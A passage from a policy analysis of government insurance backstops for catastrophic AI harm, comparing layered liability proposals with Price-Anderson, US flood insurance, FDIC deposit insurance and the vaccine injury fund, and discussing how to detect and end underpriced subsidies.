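In this example, the paper's doubt that a cap far above about $200 billion would make the developer more careful is justified unless containment costs between $60 million and $100 million a year. But the same figures are a strong argument against a cap near the nuclear level, where the developer would keep only about 8% of the benefit of containment. A government that copied the nuclear model without raising its cap would lose most of the incentive that Trout wants compulsory insurance to provide.

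A $200 billion cap raises the problem of capital again, because no private market could supply that much cover. In practice, the government would have to provide the upper layers.

### The layered proposals of 2026

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues sketched a scheme with three layers of insurance cover. CSIS puts the private layer at roughly $500 million and the developer-funded pool in the low tens of billions. The government would cover losses above both. These proportions are only illustrative.

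Applied to the four-disaster example, with a pool that ends at $20 billion and public cover that ends at $100 billion, the fair premium would divide like this:

| Layer | Payer | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|
| First $500m | Private insurers | $13m |
| $500m to $20bn | Developers' pool | $79m |
| $20bn to $100bn | Government | $88m |

Developers would pay for most of the likely disasters, but almost half of the expected payout would still fall on the government because its layer covers such a wide range of losses.

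CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop but wait before putting it into effect. It prefers Price-Anderson to the terrorism programme as a model because it thinks public money should sit above the industry's own money instead of replacing it. It argues that if private insurers can cover AI losses, the backstop "would never trigger and thus would cost nothing." The government would pay out no cash in that case, but it would still bear risk. If it gave the top layer away, developers would receive cover worth $88 million a year, even in years without a disaster.

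Both reports also describe Price-Anderson as having a government layer of coverage above the industry's. That layer ended for large reactors in 1982, leaving a legal limit on the operators' liability and a promise that Congress will consider helping. An AI backstop that guaranteed $80 billion of public money would go well beyond Price-Anderson, which both reports cite as its precedent.

Trout and colleagues have a better argument for an explicit public layer. Governments can't credibly promise not to help after a disaster, so taxpayers already back AI developers for free, and would still do so if governments refused to create an explicit backstop. Creating one and charging for it could therefore reduce the subsidy. A free backstop would only make the subsidy certain.

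The wording of the trigger could decide whether victims are paid. CSIS recommends that the law define in advance the kind of model failure that counts, the size of the losses and the official who certifies them. It cites Merck, a drug company that claimed about $1.4 billion after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. Merck's insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded, and the dispute lasted until a settlement in January 2024. But a definition based on model failure might not cover a terrorist's use of a model that worked exactly as designed, because lawyers could argue that nothing had failed.

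### Conditions and expiry dates

A government that provides the top layer can attach conditions to it. Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, disclosure rules and contributions towards programmes that deal with disruption from AI. Conditions matter most when the layer is free, because they have to replace the incentive a price would have given. In the example, the government could require the $30 million of containment in return for the free top layer. The developer would still accept, since the cover is worth $93.5 million to it before containment and $46.8 million afterwards.

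The US Department of Energy covers all the liability of the contractors who run its nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per accident, but it can fine them for breaking safety rules. Their staff can face criminal charges for knowing and wilful violations. The fines work only if inspectors find violations before an accident, so a similar AI scheme would need regular access to developers' systems.

Liability protection can also be a reward for passing a test. CSIS mentions the SAFETY Act of 2002, which gives makers of anti-terrorism technology legal protection if their products pass government vetting. Trout and colleagues warn against blanket immunity for any certified company. A developer with that immunity would have no financial reason to fix a danger the test had missed.

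Disclosure would help the government set a price. The government could require developers to report usage, serious incidents and test results, and could in turn share information with insurers. Trout and colleagues suggest sharing summary scores, which no private evaluator could produce, from classified tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons or attack computer systems.

Expiry dates force lawmakers to reconsider a subsidy, but have often failed to end it. Congress expected Price-Anderson's federal cover to be temporary and first authorised it for ten years. Senator John Tunney said in 1975 that it had been meant to give a "fledgling" industry time to establish a safety record and take on its own risks, but Congress has kept extending the Act. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended another ten years, mainly because companies were about to deploy new kinds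 of reactor, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). In 2024 Congress extended the Act by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

Forty years would be far too long for AI, where a risk estimate can be out of date within months. But a very short period would make planning hard. For example, the 2019 law ends the terrorism programme on 31 December 2027, so a three-year policy sold in late 2026 would outlast the public cover unless Congress extended it.

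The phase-out between 1975 and 1982 is a better model than a fixed date. An AI law could reduce the government's layer from the bottom up, by a dollar for each additional dollar of cover that private insurers or the developers' pool could provide. If the pool grew from $20 billion to $40 billion, public cover would begin at $40 billion, and the government's expected payout in the example would fall from $88 million to $66 million. The law would have to require developers to buy the extra private cover as soon as it was available, because they would otherwise have an incentive to keep the free public cover instead.

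A scheme with an expiry date also needs a rule for models that developers have already released. When Price-Anderson's authority to cover new reactors runs out, existing reactors keep their protection while they operate. An AI scheme could likewise close to new models on its expiry date and continue to compensate people harmed by older ones. Developers should keep paying for that cover while their models remain in use, though nobody knows when people will stop using a model that anyone can download.

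## Recognising and repairing an underpriced scheme

In 2003 the US government's flood insurance programme repaid the last of its debt to the Treasury, but three years later it owed almost $17 billion. Many of its premiums had been too low since it began in 1968, but its accounts rarely showed much sign of this before Hurricane Katrina.

### Why older buildings got a discount

Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program because private insurers could not sell flood cover at a profit. According to *Flood Insurance* (2023), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), they knew too little about flood risk to price it accurately, and a price that allowed for uncertainty and catastrophes would have been too high for many customers. Insurers of AI harm now face much the same problem.

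Under the programme, residents could buy federal flood cover if their community enforced rules on land use and building in areas likely to flood. Owners of new buildings would pay premiums that matched their risk. Owners of buildings that were already standing when the government first mapped the local flood risk, or at the end of 1974 if that was later, would pay less than their expected claims.

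The best defence of this discount is that the alternative was often no insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* explains that the discount was meant to let owners pay something towards their own recovery instead of relying entirely on disaster aid. If an owner pays $600 a year for cover with an expected payout of $1,000, the public loses $400 a year on average, compared with $1,000 if the owner buys nothing and the government pays for the whole loss after a flood. The discount also didn't reward building on sites known to be dangerous, as long as it applied only to buildings that predated the flood maps.

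That defence weakens with time, because old buildings can be replaced, raised or sold to buyers who know the mapped risk. In October 2023 about 15% of policies still had the discount. Another 15% or so kept an older, cheaper rate after a new map had put the property in a higher-risk zone, and other policyholders paid for that.

The old rates also helped some people who didn't need help. The programme covers a house for up to $250,000, and it used to charge the same for that cover on a $250,000 house as on a $5 million one. A flood has to destroy the cheaper house to cause a full payout, but only has to damage 5% of the expensive one. GAO found that the old rates therefore tended to undercharge owners of expensive homes and overcharge owners of modest ones.

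### How the debt grew

Before 2005 the National Flood Insurance Program's largest debt since the 1990s had been $917 million. It borrowed $16.6 billion in the 2006 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). By September 2017 it had reached its legal borrowing limit of $30.4 billion. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt the next month, and two weeks later the programme borrowed another $6.1 billion to pay for that year's hurricanes. It now owes $22.5 billion. Interest costs about $619 million a year, or 13% of the $4.6 billion yearly revenue reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties*.

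A debt doesn't prove that premiums were too low, because even a scheme with fair premiums could run out of money if a catastrophe like Katrina came early. FEMA (2025) says that the US flood insurance programme it runs was not designed to pay for several catastrophes in one year without extra help. But a scheme with fair premiums should expect to repay its loans with surpluses from quieter years, and GAO thinks this programme probably never will. Repaying the debt over 30 years would cost about $1.9 billion a year, equivalent to a 60% surcharge on every policy in the first year. GAO attributes the debt largely to the discounts that Congress required.

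Under the law, current and future policyholders are expected to repay the federal flood insurance program's debt, so someone who buys a first policy today helps pay for Katrina. GAO objects that this breaks actuarial principles, since a premium should cover the policyholder's own future losses. An AI pool that borrowed from the government after a disaster would have the same problem. A developer founded five years after the disaster would help pay for an accident at a company that might no longer exist.

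### Repeated claims and new building

GAO's *Flood Risk Mitigation* (2026) reports that 48% of the money the programme has paid in claims has gone to properties with at least two losses. Properties that have flooded repeatedly and that nobody has since protected make up about 2.5% of current policies. The two figures cover different groups, so they don't mean that 2.5% of policies received 48% of the money. Some houses would flood repeatedly at any premium, but a low premium gives the owner less reason to raise the house or move.

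Cheap insurance also encourages people to build in dangerous places, according to research cited in *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes* (Schernberg, 2026), a review of 14 schemes for the Geneva Association. Subsidised flood insurance in the United States supported renewed development in high-risk floodplains and attracted or kept residents there. Local governments had a reason to allow this development because they collected taxes on the new houses while the federal programme paid for the flood damage. In Britain, property values in high-risk areas rose after Flood Re, a subsidised scheme, began in 2016.

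Insurance is not the only reason developers build on land that floods. Flood Re doesn't cover recently built homes, but developers in England still build on this land because demand for housing is so strong. Savings on premiums can also be too small to change what people do. In one of Schernberg's examples, an American household spends $60,000 to raise its house, receives a $30,000 grant and saves $1,000 a year on insurance, so it would take 30 years to recover the rest.

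Schernberg argues that sharing risk so often gets in the way of reducing it mainly because of timing. Governments can usually pass an insurance scheme within two years, and a promise to pay for future disasters costs nothing in this year's budget. Flood defences and building rules take much longer, require money or lose votes immediately, and earn politicians little credit for the floods they prevent. The insurance therefore comes first and reduces the pressure for defences and building rules. A government could easily do the same with AI by passing a free backstop within months and leaving containment standards for later.

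The Geneva Association prefers risk-based prices, but it represents insurers, who would like less subsidised competition. GAO, which does not sell insurance, also recommends charging for the risk and helping poorer households separately.

### The slow move to risk-based rates

In 2012 Congress tried to end the discounts quickly. Under the Biggert-Waters Act, a home sold after the law passed lost its discount at once, and most other main homes would lose theirs over five years once their area had a new flood map. After a political backlash, Congress reversed much of this in 2014. It restored the discount for homes that had been sold and limited premium increases for most discounted main homes to 5–15% a year. Increases for businesses and second homes stayed at 25% a year.

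FEMA introduced a new pricing method, Risk Rating 2.0, for new policies in October 2021 and for existing ones from April 2022. It uses computer models of floods to estimate the risk to each building, and accounts for rebuilding costs and flooding from heavy rain. About 19% of policyholders got an immediate premium cut. But the median premium at the end of 2022 was $689, and it would have to reach $1,288 to cover the full risk. Premiums for 9% of policyholders will eventually rise by more than 300%.

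FEMA's "full-risk" premium includes expenses, reinsurance and a charge for risk, so it is higher than an actuarially fair premium. Those expenses include about 30% of what customers pay, which goes to the companies that sell the policies. A policy priced slightly below its full-risk premium may therefore still cost more than its expected claims.

The law limits most increases to 18% a year. GAO calculated how long the change would take under different limits and how much revenue the programme would lose in the meantime.

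| Limit on yearly increases | Years until 95% of policies pay full-risk premiums | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 9% for everyone | 34 | $69 billion |
| Present limits (18% for most policies) | 15 | $27 billion |
| 25% for everyone | 11 | $18 billion |

Some people have responded to the higher prices by dropping their insurance. Claims Journal (2025) describes a study that compared areas facing large increases with areas facing small ones, to separate the effect of the new prices from a decline that had already begun. *FEMA's Risk Rating 2.0 is reshaping flood insurance*, an InsuranceNewsNet article by the researchers, reports that new policies fell by roughly 11–39% and renewals by 5–13%, depending on the size of the increase. The falls were largest in poorer areas.

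A group of senators wants FEMA to stop the change, arguing in Magnolia Tribune's *Mississippi Senators want FEMA to halt implementation of Biden-era NFIP Risk Rating* (2026) that people who drop out will rely on disaster aid, so the new prices could eventually cost taxpayers more. This was also the original defence of the discount, and the study gives it some support. But it is a better argument for helping people who can't afford the premium than for hiding the risk from everyone. A council that President Trump set up to review FEMA concluded that Risk Rating 2.0 needs improvement but should stay, according to CBS News' *As risk rises, costly coverage causes thousands of Texans drop flood insurance*. Congress has still not agreed on a lasting reform. It had passed 35 short extensions of the programme between late 2017 and March 2026, and the latest runs until 11 December, as NAHB's *National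 Flood Insurance Program Extended Through Dec. 11* (2026) reports.

### Deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, charged every bank the same rate for more than half a century. From 1935 the rate was about 8.3 cents per $100 of deposits, though the FDIC later gave banks rebates in good years.

There were reasonable arguments for charging all banks the same rate for deposit insurance. The insurance stops customers from rushing to withdraw their money, which helps safe banks as well as weak ones. Nobody in the 1930s could measure a bank's risk very well, and a high premium could push a struggling bank into failure. Inspectors and strict rules also limited what banks could do, and very few banks failed for about three decades after the Second World War.

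The weakness showed among savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent the money for houses. A separate federal insurer covered them, also at a flat rate. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, many associations had to pay depositors more than they earned on their old mortgages. Much of the industry would have been insolvent if it had valued those mortgages at market prices. In 1980 Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per depositor, and over the next two years it let the associations make riskier loans.

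The owners of an insolvent association had reason to gamble, because they would keep the profit if the gamble succeeded and the insurer would pay if it failed. Depositors had no reason to leave, and the premium didn't rise with the risk. The insurer lacked the money to close all the insolvent associations, so many stayed open and kept lending. Congress abolished the insurer in 1989. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) puts the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion.

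Researchers haven't agreed on how much of this came from mispriced insurance. Kane (1989), in *The S&L Insurance Mess*, mainly blamed the subsidy to risk-taking and officials who hid the losses by keeping insolvent associations open. Others emphasise interest rates, looser rules or fraud. Rough arithmetic suggests the premium can't be the whole explanation. The associations held roughly $900 billion of deposits in the mid-1980s. Collecting $153 billion from them over ten years would have required an annual premium of about $1.70 per $100 of deposits, 20 times the basic rate, which hardly any of them could have paid. A premium that rose with risk might have discouraged the gambling early on, but it would have had little effect on an association with nothing left to lose. At that point the insurer needed the power and money to close it. An AI developer close to bankruptcy would likewise have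 nothing left to lose.

In 1991 Congress ordered the FDIC to charge for risk, and from 1993 rates ran from 23 to 31 cents per $100 of deposits. A 1996 law then barred the FDIC from charging well-run, well-capitalised banks once the fund had reached its target, and for the next ten years more than 90% of banks paid nothing. Even a bank that opened in 2000, and so had contributed nothing, could double its insured deposits for free. Older banks could at least argue that they had already filled the fund and that further premiums would just be a tax. Congress lifted the ban in 2006, shortly before the financial crisis. By the end of 2009 the fund was about $21 billion in deficit, and the FDIC made banks pay three years of premiums in advance, when many of them could least afford it.

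The present formula bases premiums on supervisors' ratings and on financial measures such as a bank's capital. Since 2011 the FDIC has applied the rate to a bank's assets minus its tangible equity, so a bank can't avoid paying by borrowing from investors instead of depositors. The rates that took effect in January 2023 ranged from 5 cents per $100 for the safest banks to 32 cents for the riskiest, before further adjustments.

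The free decade shows the danger of an AI pool ceasing to collect premiums when its fund reaches a target. Each developer's fair premium depends on the harm it might do next year, not on the size of the fund, which reflects past premiums and luck.

### Why a flat charge may do less harm for vaccines

The US vaccine injury fund has moved in the opposite direction, from different rates to a flat one. Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 because lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine were driving manufacturers out of the market. People injured by a covered vaccine must claim from the fund before they can sue the manufacturer, but they don't have to prove fault to claim.

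A tax on each dose pays for the fund. At first the tax varied widely: $4.56 for the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, $4.44 for measles, mumps and rubella, and 29 cents for polio. Since 1997 it has been 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. Both three-disease vaccines therefore carry a tax of $2.25, even if one causes more injuries than the other. The flat tax is simple, and officials don't have to guess the injury rate of each new vaccine. It has also raised enough money overall, since the fund holds several billion dollars. (That is partly because the law limits what victims receive. A family gets $250,000 for a death.)

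A manufacturer can't do much to exploit the flat rate. It needs a licence, based on clinical trials, before it can sell a vaccine, and public health officials largely decide who should receive it and how often. If a vaccine turns out to be dangerous, doctors usually find out from a small number of separate injuries. A rotavirus vaccine licensed in August 1998 was off the market by October 1999, after reports that it caused a rare bowel obstruction in infants. Vaccination also protects people who haven't been vaccinated, so a high tax that discouraged it could cause more deaths than it prevented.

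Still, the tax gives manufacturers no reward for designing a safer vaccine. The threat of lawsuits doesn't either, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the Act bars claims over a vaccine's design, so pressure for safer designs has to come from regulators. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the ruling left nobody to make sure manufacturers improved their designs as science advanced.

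An AI developer can decide for itself how powerful a model to build and how many copies to run, and its first serious failure might not be small. A flat AI premium would be easier to defend if developers had to pass tests as demanding as vaccine trials to get a licence.

### What to check before a disaster

A regulator can test whether premiums reflect safety by removing one important safeguard, on paper, from a developer's file and asking for a new quote. If the price stays the same, the premium does not reflect safety. Flat premiums for bank deposit insurance would have failed this test.

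Low reserves don't necessarily show that a scheme is underpriced. The flood programme held about $1.7 billion in September 2025, against a legal target of about $13 billion, which is worrying for a scheme that faces large floods every few years. But for a rare AI catastrophe, even a fairly priced fund would hold only a fraction of one payout for decades. A better test is to compare each year's premiums with the average annual loss, which someone independent should model. In the four-disaster example, developers paying $60 million a year for the layer from $15 billion to $100 billion would cover 64% of the expected annual loss of $93.5 million.

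Another sign is growth in the riskiest part of the business. *The $2.6+ Billion That Remains*, by Neptune Flood, which sells policies that compete with federal flood cover, calls Florida the federal programme's most heavily subsidised state. It reports that Florida's share of the programme's cover has risen from 28.0% to 32.3% since October 2021. The share rose because people elsewhere dropped their cover faster, which doesn't necessarily mean Floridians took more risks. An AI regulator could track how much of the industry's computing goes to models with the worst safety ratings, or to agents that act without supervision. If that share rises while premiums stay the same, the scheme may be subsidising the growth.

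Postponed premium increases are the easiest sign of underpricing to see. The 2014 reversal and each short extension of the flood programme were public. The law could require the government to publish the cost of every delay. For one developer that receives the top layer free, a two-year postponement would cost $187 million in expected payouts.

None of these signs proves that a scheme is underpriced. A planned premium increase may be late, for example, because new evidence has lowered the estimated risk. But a scheme that showed all of them would need a very good explanation.

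### Ending an AI subsidy

A limit on yearly increases suits flood insurance because the risk to a house changes slowly. GAO assumed that it would grow by about 0.3% a year. AI risk could grow much faster. Suppose a developer pays $8 million for cover with a fair premium of $20 million, and the premium rises by the legal maximum of 18% a year. If the risk stays the same, the developer will pay the fair price in the sixth year. But if the fair premium grows by 30% a year, the developer will be paying $18 million after five years for cover worth $74 million, and the subsidy will have grown from $12 million to $56 million a year. A percentage limit would also prevent any increase in a premium that started at zero.

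A shrinking rebate would work better. The government could charge the full $93.5 million for the top layer from the start and pay the developer a fixed rebate of $40 million in the first year, $30 million in the second, and so on down to zero. The developer would pay only $53.5 million at first, after the rebate, but it would still save $46.8 million by halving its risk. The rebate would also appear in the budget every year, as GAO wants for help with flood premiums. Schernberg prefers performance milestones to fixed dates for ending public support. Milestones would make sense for passing layers to private insurers, but a developer could keep its rebate for longer by delaying a milestone that depended on its own progress.

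Flood insurance has more than 4.5 million policies and pays claims every year, yet most of its underpricing did not become apparent until 2005. An AI scheme might have five policies. In the four-disaster example, if the developers' risks were independent, the top layer would have about a 90% chance of going 20 years without a claim, however low the premium. Claims on the first $1 billion would be more informative, since at least one would be likely in that time, but they would mostly concern the $1 billion disaster. Public terrorism schemes show how long a scheme can go without a large claim, since none of those in Schernberg's review has ever drawn on its state guarantee.

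The politics would also differ from those of flood insurance, where millions of voting households notice a higher bill. Five developers have few votes, but they can hire lobbyists, threaten to move abroad and point to a record without a single claim. Their insurance would be compulsory, so they could not drop it as homeowners have done. The regulator would have to justify each increase with models and inspections, before any disaster had shown it was right.
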